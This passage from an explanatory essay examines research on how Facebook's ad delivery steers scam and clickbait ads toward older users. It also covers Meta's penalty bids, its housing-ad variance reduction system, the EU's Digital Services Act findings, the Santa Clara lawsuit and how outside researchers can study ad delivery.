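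Users' own behavior could also explain the differences, since older participants may have clicked on more clickbait. *From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related effect on TikTok, using automated accounts to control behavior. Ads made up 29.4% of the videos overall, but as much as 37.6% when accounts liked or shared videos. Commenting did not have the same effect. The experiment shows that behavior can change what advertising a person gets, although it took place on a different platform and measured the number of ads, not how many were scams. Meta has also found internally that people who click on scam ads see more of them.

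The 2023 study has no data on clicks, so it can't show whether older participants saw different ads because of their own behavior or because of what Facebook assumed about them. Facebook's software selects the ads in both cases, but only in the second would two people with identical histories see different ads because of their ages.

Ali and colleagues had no data on budgets, but they reply that they compared shares of each participant's ads, not numbers of ads. This accounts for differences in how much people use Facebook, because someone who scrolls twice as long sees more ads of every kind, but it doesn't account for differences in price between kinds of ads. Suppose two participants each see 50 default-targeted ads, and clickbait advertisers win two extra auctions for the older one because the competition is weaker. Clickbait's share is then 4 percentage points higher for the older participant,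 about the size of the gap in the study.

### Experiments that change only the ad

Researchers can rule out more of these explanations by buying the ads themselves. In the 2019 experiments, Ali and colleagues ran ads at the same time with the same target audience, budget and goal, so the ads faced the same competition and differed only in content. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female, mostly because of their images.

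To find out whether Facebook was reacting to viewers' clicks or to the image itself, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the picture. With all US users eligible, pictures chosen to appeal to men reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for pictures chosen to appeal to women. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook must have been predicting their interest from the image. Its predictions presumably drew on what earlier users had clicked, so the result does not rule out an indirect influence from user behavior.

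The same experiment supports the reasoning about audience size. When the researchers limited the ads to lists of a few hundred thousand people, Facebook had fewer people to choose from, and the audiences were about 43% and 39% male, a gap of 4 points instead of 15.

Those experiments measured gender and race. Sehgal and Svirsky (2024), in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, also reported age. They bought Instagram ads for wedding photographers, with the same caption, budget and targeting each time, and varied the couple's skin color and how closely the photo was cropped. For couples with light skin, cropping the same photo more closely raised the share of viewers aged 45 and over from 9% to 26% and lowered the share of women from 84% to 39%. The age gap in the Facebook study is well within what delivery optimization can produce.

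Sehgal and Svirsky also tried to separate viewers' preferences from Meta's choices. Zooming in increased likes by 6.4 percentage points more for couples with light skin than for couples with dark skin. Accounting for viewers' age and gender reduced this difference only to 5.6 points, which suggests that viewers' preferences caused much of it. However, Meta could have selected viewers in ways the researchers couldn't see.

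Meta's tool for dividing a budget between ads then magnified the preference. Spending was equal with the tool off, but 64% went to the photos of people with light skin when it was on. The researchers had not planned this last test in advance, and wedding photos are very different from scam ads. But if older people are slightly more likely to click on clickbait, the same process could turn a small difference in clicks into a larger one in exposure.

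### Scam ads and age targeting in Austria

A much larger study appears to contradict the finding that scammers use age targeting. Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell (2025), in *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms*, concluded that fraudulent advertisers rarely filter by age or gender. KommAustria, Austria's communications regulator, commissioned the study from a research institute in Vienna. EU law requires Meta to publish some targeting details for each ad, and Meta's ad library also breaks down the audience reached by age and gender. The researchers searched ads in the library that ran between September and November 2025 for phrases typical of eight kinds of fraudulent or misleading ads, then removed those that clearly came from legitimate companies.

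Their count of 634,000 ads includes an extrapolated total for online gambling, by far the largest group, because Meta limits how much anyone can search. Advertisers opened 93% of the ads to all genders and used the standard age range of 18 to 65 for 64%. "Rarely" is therefore fair for gender but too strong for age, since more than a third of the ads had a different age range.

The Austrian and American results may not conflict. If scammers usually leave the age range open and ordinary advertisers often narrow it, scam ads will include older people more often than other ads. The Austrian study can't confirm this, because it did not include ordinary ads. The library also omits interests and lookalike audiences, so an ad without an age filter may still have had a carefully chosen audience.

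Auer and colleagues' data on ads for dubious dietary supplements are the closest thing to a large-scale repeat of the default-targeting test. Advertisers had set no age or gender for 94% of the ads, yet people aged 45 and over made up 74% of the audience in Austria. The age data may contain errors, because 17% of that audience was aged 18 to 24 and only 2% was aged 25 to 34, a drop that Auer and colleagues do not explain. If the broad pattern is right, Meta's delivery algorithm probably showed these ads to older people because of the product, as it might with ads for honest health products.

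Other kinds of fraud had younger audiences. People aged 65 and over made up 30% of the audience for the supplement ads, but 10% for subscription traps, such as IQ tests with hidden fees, and 5% for gambling. So whether older people see more scams than younger people may depend on which scams are running.

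## What does the study imply for holding platforms to account?

The study supports holding platforms responsible for how they deliver ads as well as which ads they accept. The result for ads with default targeting suggests that Facebook's delivery optimization helped cause the age gap. If it did, rules about advertisers and ad content will address only part of the problem. Ali and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of sensitive ads and limits on optimizing the delivery of bad ads that get through review.

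Facebook's rules for sensitive ads mostly concern who may advertise and who is old enough to see the ad. For example, financial advertisers need authorization from regulators, and weight-loss programs can target only adults. Ali and colleagues argue that platforms do too little to protect people with addictions or mental illness from these ads. But protecting them without side effects is hard. To keep gambling ads away from people with gambling problems, Facebook would have to infer who has one, which many users would consider an invasion of privacy. Stricter rules for everyone would also affect ads for savings accounts and ordinary credit cards.

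The second recommendation follows more directly from the study's results. Ali and colleagues suggest an "optimization vacuum" for problematic content, which could mean showing such ads without personalization, or hardly showing them at all. Once a problematic ad passes review, Facebook personalizes it like any other ad. Facebook says it ranks clickbait lower, but Ali and colleagues reply that some users still see it and come to harm.

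An invented example shows what the weaker version could achieve. Suppose a scammer can afford 100,000 impressions, 5% of users are susceptible, and the scam works on 2% of the susceptible people who see it and 0.1% of everyone else. If Facebook shows the ad at random, about 195 people fall for the scam. If Facebook learns who responds and gives susceptible people half of the impressions, 1,050 do. Removing personalization would therefore prevent about four-fifths of the harm and might make the scam unprofitable, but about 195 people would still lose money.

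### Why not just remove the ads?

Platforms often suspect fraud without being sure, which complicates the argument that a platform able to identify a scam well enough to limit its delivery could presumably remove it. According to internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025, the company bans an advertiser only if its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud.

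Suppose Meta's systems rate each of 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be a fraud. If the ratings are accurate, 90 of them are frauds, yet Meta bans none. Banning all 100 would shut out ten honest businesses. If Meta limited the delivery of their ads instead, those ten would lose some sales but could keep advertising, so Meta could justify this on weaker evidence than a ban.

Meta already does something similar. In 2024 it introduced "penalty bids", which charge suspected fraudsters more to win ad auctions if they fall below the threshold for a ban. According to the documents, the aim was to cut scammers' profits and the number of people who see their ads. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. So the objection that Meta would simply remove doubtful ads doesn't match how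 its system works.

Penalty bids don't necessarily stop Facebook from steering scams toward susceptible people, though. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write the total value score that decides Meta's auctions as a formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Suppose a scammer bids $10 per click, and the estimated action rate (here, the predicted chance of a click) is 4% for one user and 1% for another. Ignoring ad quality, the ad scores $0.40 for the first user and $0.10 for the second, so it beats a rival ad that scores $0.08 for both. If a penalty halves the effective bid, the scores fall to $0.20 and $0.05, and the scam reaches only the first user. A uniform penalty would therefore reduce total views but concentrate the remaining views on the people most likely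 to click. To prevent that, Meta would also have to stop using individual predictions for suspicious ads.

According to the same Reuters documents, people who click on scam ads tend to be shown more of them, because Meta's personalization system tries to match ads to people's interests. This is good evidence that the mechanism Ali and colleagues want to limit affects who sees scam ads. It doesn't show that older users are affected more, because that would depend on who clicks.

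The documents also suggest that Meta could remove many more scams than it does. A small advertiser could receive at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could accumulate more than 500 strikes. In 2024 a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's ad revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Limits on delivery would still be useful for the ads that remain, but these examples are a reason not to accept such limits as a substitute for removal.

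Some scams also get through because Meta's rules don't cover them. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as major technology companies. Better detection wouldn't help with these unless Meta also changed its rules.

### How much money is involved?

Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

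The projection is not comparable with the study's finding that 1.8% of labeled ads were deceptive and 0.8% potentially prohibited. The projection covers Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, while the study counted ads shown to a US panel in 2021 and 2022. The study's annotators also required evidence of deception.

In a narrower internal estimate, Meta put its annual revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion of these ads a day.

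These sums give Meta a reason to go slowly. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers was told not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta did plan to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

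### A precedent in housing ads

Meta already limits delivery optimization for some lawful ads. In 2022 it settled a case in which the US Justice Department alleged discrimination in housing ads, and agreed to build a "variance reduction system" that brings the makeup of each housing ad's audience closer to that of the people eligible to see it. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

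The system measures the gap between two audiences. The first is the eligible audience, which it weights by how many ads of any kind each person saw in the past 30 days. The second is the audience that has actually seen the ad. For each characteristic, such as gender:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of the difference between a group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions

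If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 70% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (20 + 20) = 20 percentage points. Meta would have to move a fifth of all impressions from women to men to close the gap.

Once the ad starts running, the system periodically measures the variance and raises or lowers the ad's bids for different users to reduce it. Meta uses the gender people report and estimates race from surname and ZIP code. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement requires variance to be at most 10 points by gender for 91.7% of ads and by race for 81%.

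Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads. For each of six products or services, including golf, a hair product and two universities, they ran pairs of ads, one with the label that marks an ad as housing and one without. They tested gender and race separately on three audiences, for 36 pairs in all. Each ad had a $20 budget and ran for a day.

The variance by race was above 10 points in all 18 race tests without the system, and below 10 points in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5. The variance by gender had less room to fall, because it was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 tests without the system. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the system on. This makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been, but it is unlikely to explain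 such a large change.

The system brought an improvement, but on average, ads reached 9.8% fewer people with it on, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six detailed comparisons for the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups, including the one that was originally underserved.

The system also seemed to work less well where the law didn't require it. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the hair product ad's audience was Black. Labeling the ad as housing reduced this to about 44%, but labeling it as a job or credit ad reduced it only to between 55% and 60%. The comparison used one ad and three audiences, so it is weak evidence about job and credit ads in general. It is still a reason to put binding targets in any rule about scams.

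### Could the same approach work for scams?

Scam ads mostly fall outside Meta's variance reduction system, which covers ads for housing, jobs and credit. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) explain in *Into the Unknown* that advertisers must disclose when an ad belongs to one of these categories, and that other advertisers can opt in by using the label. Meta also checks for unlabeled ads, so the system may cover a fake job offer or loan. But someone selling a fake investment course has no reason to opt in. The system that Imana and colleagues evaluated also balances audiences by gender and race but not age, so it wouldn't address the age disparity that is the study's clearest finding.

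Meta could apply the same measure to age. In the study's model for ads with default targeting, clickbait made up 2.3% of the ads shown to the baseline group and 6.4% of those shown to otherwise identical older people. If older people made up a third of the panel and everyone saw the same number of ads, older people would have received roughly 58% of the clickbait. The variance would be about 25 points, well above the 10-point threshold for housing ads, but this estimate is based on few ads and treats all clickbait as one campaign.

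However, equal exposure is the wrong goal for a scam. Balancing the audience by age could mean showing the scam to more young people without reducing the total number of victims. The side effects that Imana and colleagues criticize in housing ads, higher costs and fewer people reached, would be benefits here. The precedent is still useful because it shows that Meta can measure an ad's audience while the ad runs and change its bids in response. Meta could combine this mechanism with its existing fraud estimates to restrict the delivery of suspicious ads without relying on advertisers to label them.

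The settlement's targets also give every ad equal weight, no matter how often it is seen. Using 2024 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads, which the race target would allow, could leave out 79% of all impressions. They did not show that Meta does this. A rule about scams should avoid this loophole, because scam campaigns can be huge and a rule that counted ads could miss most of the harm. Reuters reported that four campaigns Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month.

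### What regulators are asking for

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU.

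The Commission gave two grounds. First, Meta had not properly assessed the risk, including tactics such as using AI-generated images of public figures to promote investments. Second, its countermeasures were too weak. For example, it had failed to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam ads, and had not given users adequate tools to report them. The Commission suggested that Meta could:

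- verify who is behind the ads
- make it easy to report suspected scams in large numbers
- use the best available evidence on scammers' tactics in its risk assessments
- share warning signs with banks and other trusted organizations
- give human reviewers better training and resources
- detect and act on scam ads more effectively

None of these remedies mentions personalization or unequal exposure. Meta could still offer limits on delivery, since the last remedy is broad enough to include them and the list only gives examples. But Meta could do everything on the list and still steer the remaining scams toward the people most likely to respond. The Commission's announcement does not mention the 2023 study. The consumer group BEUC had sent the Commission evidence and asked it to speed up the investigation, according to BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms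 consumer concerns*.

Meta can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to the Associated Press story *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (ABC News, 2026). That count doesn't measure how many scams remained or who saw them.

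A California lawsuit comes closer to the study's concern. In May 2026, Santa Clara County sued Meta over scam ads, as the county's outside law firm, BLB&G, announced in *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026). The county alleges that Meta's algorithms steer deceptive ads toward the people most vulnerable to them, including those who clicked on scam ads before. It wants the court to order Meta to make changes, repay victims' losses and pay civil penalties, with higher penalties for violations that affected older people.

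According to Insurance Journal (2026), the complaint cites the leaked documents that Reuters reported on, so it should not count as independent confirmation of them. Meta told the Mountain View Voice that the Reuters reporting "distorts our motives" and that it would fight the lawsuit. The county says Meta uses penalty bids to charge scammers a premium instead of stopping them, while Meta says the higher price deters them. Both could be partly right, since the policy seems to have reduced scams while letting Meta profit from the rest.

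Losses to scams on social media are large enough to justify regulators' attention, whatever Facebook's exact share of the blame. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, about eight times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). The FTC received reports of larger losses from scams that began on Facebook than from those on any other social platform. These figures include scams that began with hacked accounts and other approaches, as well as those that began with ads.

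Most fraud victims never report their losses. Novak reports that the FTC estimated the true cost of all types of fraud against people aged 60 and over in 2025 at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion. The range is so wide because nobody knows how many large losses go unreported.

### Can outside researchers check?

Regulators and courts can demand Meta's internal records, but outside researchers often have to find their own ways to get data. The 2023 study used a browser extension to collect ads automatically, which Facebook's terms of service forbid. Ali and colleagues argue that the public benefit outweighed the risk to Facebook. Their university's ethics board approved the project, and participants agreed to take part. The extension caused no additional ad impressions, and the only extra requests to Facebook were for targeting details and audience sizes.

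To protect participants, Ali and colleagues gave only the research team access to the data and did not plan to release it generally. This makes it harder for others to check the labels or rerun the models.

Ali and colleagues argue that collecting content people could view anyway does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. They cite *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that interpreted the law narrowly. This defense covers only the hacking law, so Facebook can still ban people who break its terms, which could end a study that depends on their accounts.

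Researchers can avoid this problem by buying test ads. Imana and colleagues used only tools that any advertiser has, so others can repeat their experiments without special access. Their method also provides a check that the settlement lacks, because the outside reviewer who verifies Meta's compliance relies on aggregated figures from Meta and runs no test ads. But test ads show how Meta treats the researchers' own ads, not which scams appear in people's feeds, and researchers can't ethically run real scams to find out.

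Public ad libraries, such as the one behind the Austrian fraud study, cover other advertisers' ads but not what any one person saw. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from large platforms to study risks in the EU. This data could include records of ad delivery, but the law doesn't provide the same access for research on risks to users in the United States.
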